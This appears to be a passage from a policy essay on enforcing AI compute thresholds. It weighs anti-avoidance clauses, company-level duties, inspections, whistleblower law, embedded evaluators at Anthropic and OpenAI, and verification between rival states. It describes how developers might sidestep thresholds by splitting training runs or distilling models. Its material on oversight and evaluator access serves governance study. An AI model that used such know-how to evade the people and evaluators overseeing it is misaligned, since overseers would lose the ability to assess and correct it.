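Regulators may lack the skill to do any of this. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told a conference that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She added that testing a complete AI agent, including the software around the model, is still expensive.

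Because serious tests are expensive, regulators would still need compute as a first filter to choose which of the millions of models in circulation to test. A cheap screening test for popular models below the compute threshold would catch some of the others that deserve a serious test.

### Regulating the company

Many of the accounting disputes described earlier arise over which computation belongs to one model, and they matter less if the duties apply to the company instead. A law could require any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research to protect all its weights, report all its large training runs and assess the risks of everything it uses internally. The company could not then avoid these duties by splitting a run into stages or calling a teacher model a separate project. SB 53 partly takes this approach by imposing more duties on developers with over $500 million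 in revenue, though it still relies on a compute threshold to identify them.

Banking supervisors learned to look at whole companies after the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in 1991. The bank had divided its business among Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and other places, so no supervisor saw all of it. In 1992, the Basel Committee of banking supervisors set a standard that one home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole.

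Evaluators have tried something similar with AI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside each company, rather than from one named model.

Company-level rules provide the least coverage when the danger comes from a small company or an individual. A start-up that distils a strong model, or a person who fine-tunes open weights at home, would fall below any reasonable spending threshold. Companies can also rearrange their legal boundaries, as Enron did, so the law would need a broad definition of control and probably an anti-avoidance clause.

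Liability for harm applies to companies of any size. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a court could treat heavy use of training compute as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the danger, even if the law sets no threshold. But a court would usually consider this only after somebody had been hurt.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

All four approaches need information that companies have little reason to volunteer. An inspector can ask for contracts, read meeting minutes or interview engineers. Companies would find it hard to coach several people perfectly if each had to describe the same decision separately.

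Inspections work only where the inspectors can go. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities at Tuwaitha and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which widens inspectors' access in countries that accept it. An AI inspector who may visit only registered data centres has the same limited access that the agency had before 1991.

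Whistleblowers can tell inspectors which building to search, and they can also reveal creative compliance, provided the law protects people who report conduct that may be legal. In the LuxLeaks affair of 2014, journalists published hundreds of lawful tax rulings that Luxembourg had granted to multinational companies. Two former employees of the accounting firm PwC had supplied documents. Luxembourg's courts convicted both in 2016, and one of them, Raphaël Halet, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights only in 2023.

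The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive partly solves this. It defines a breach to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules, which is close to a definition of creative compliance. The AI Act applies the directive to reports of "infringements", which may turn out to be a narrower term. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to the public, even if the developer has broken no law, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who noticed the weights going to a rented cluster might not qualify. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would cover AI workers more broadly.

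Even a well-protected employee can report a problem only if they know about it. Someone who prepares one dataset may not know that the model trained on it will stay just under a threshold, or why.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A resident evaluator works inside the company and doesn't have to wait for a tip. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outsiders such access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement, with METR, in October. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

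Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's differ a good deal. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives many of Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) give OpenAI's.

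| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, with company laptops and office space | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
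| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for any non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions |

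Anthropic gave up any right to veto METR's reports, though it decides what falls into the redaction categories. OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like".

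Conversations with staff are the most restricted part of OpenAI's programme. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, that Apollo needs pre-approval for the employees it talks to, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

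Anthropic's terms look much better than OpenAI's for catching creative compliance. METR's first assessment at OpenAI focuses on one large reinforcement learning run. An evaluator confined to that run could examine it thoroughly and never learn of a teacher model, a partner firm or a rented cluster. An evaluator who can move between teams and read their messages has a fair chance of finding out why the company divided its work as it did.

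### Evidence the public cannot see

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic gives an early idea of how much outsiders will learn. According to Bot Mutiny, METR contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR reports that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this study. The redaction right it announced in October is narrower, so later reports may be more open.

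They may not be open about compute, however. Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive, and a reader would need that information to judge whether a company had respected a compute threshold.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full report in November 2026. Anthropic's Pip White (2026) refused, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the report but did not justify withholding a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. His argument seems right, since bank examiners also don't publish most of what they see, but they report to a public authority.

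*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the terms came out, focuses on the difference in authority. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and too many personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

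Anthropic compares its arrangement with resident bank examiners, but those examiners had legal powers that METR lacks and still failed to prevent serious problems. Dozens of federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a trading desk in London lost about $6 billion, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had kept information from them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, and a Federal Reserve review concluded that its supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough.

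No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies only pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make evaluation compulsory. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme, and developers would have to take part in order to deploy an advanced model. But the bill defines an advanced model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that stayed below that threshold would not have to be evaluated. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

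### Which remedy covers which gap

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each remedy deals with four gaps that have come up repeatedly.

| Remedy | Fine-tuning elsewhere | Narrow accounting | Capability without compute | Disputed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-avoidance clause | Good against developers, useless against strangers | Good, but slow | Poor, since efficiency is not avoidance | Fair, with evidence of motive |
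| Designation | Fair, if the regulator hears of the model | Good | Good | Poor |
| Capability trigger | Good, if someone tests the changed model | Good | Good, within the limits of the tests | Poor |
| Company-level duties | Good for the company's own work | Good | Fair, large companies only | Fair |
| Inspections and interviews | Fair, at known sites | Good | Fair | Good |
| Whistleblowers | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good |
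| Resident evaluators | Fair | Good, if their access is broad | Good | Good, if they can talk to staff |

Changes to the rule work best for problems of accounting and capability, while judging a developer's purpose is better left to people. A regulator could reasonably start with a designation power and whistleblower protection, which are inexpensive and already partly in force in Europe. Resident evaluators would make the designation power more useful, because they would know about a strong internal model long before the public did. The only remedy that does much about strangers using open weights is a capability test before the developer releases them.

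### Discretion between rival states

Within one country, a company that disagrees with a regulator's judgement can appeal to a court that both sides accept. The United States and China have no such court for an AI treaty. If an American official decided that a Chinese laboratory had obeyed the treaty's words but defeated its purpose, China could reject that judgement.

The United States and the Soviet Union had this kind of argument over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, because a radar in the interior could help to direct a missile defence. It exempted radars for tracking objects in space. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and the Soviet Union insisted that it was for tracking space objects. Photographs established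 the radar's location and direction within months, but the dispute over its purpose lasted until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

Inspections can also make a state less safe, because the openness that proves compliance can expose its secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Anthropic would not show redacted evidence to a committee of a friendly parliament, so a government is unlikely to let a rival's experts read its laboratories' internal messages.

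Harack and colleagues therefore look mainly to technology for verification. They assume, pessimistically, that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for work they want to keep secret. On those assumptions, they judge that rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose verification devices and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where software could examine sensitive records without revealing them. Even then, detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify.

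Such a system would test rules that the parties had already turned into software, so it would miss the same things as other automated checks. Human discretion could catch them, but it requires the trust that automation was supposed to replace.

Arms control offers two ways of dealing with this. The first is to admit inspectors but give them a narrow, countable task. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, checking that the missiles leaving it were not of a banned type. They had no right to roam the factory or ask what the missiles were for. An inspector at a data centre could similarly count chips and check seals without seeing any model weights.

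The second is to inspect each other much more freely once relations improve. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have run a joint nuclear agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's facilities. But the two countries had spent the previous decade ending their nuclear rivalry, and their presidents had already toured each other's secret enrichment plants.
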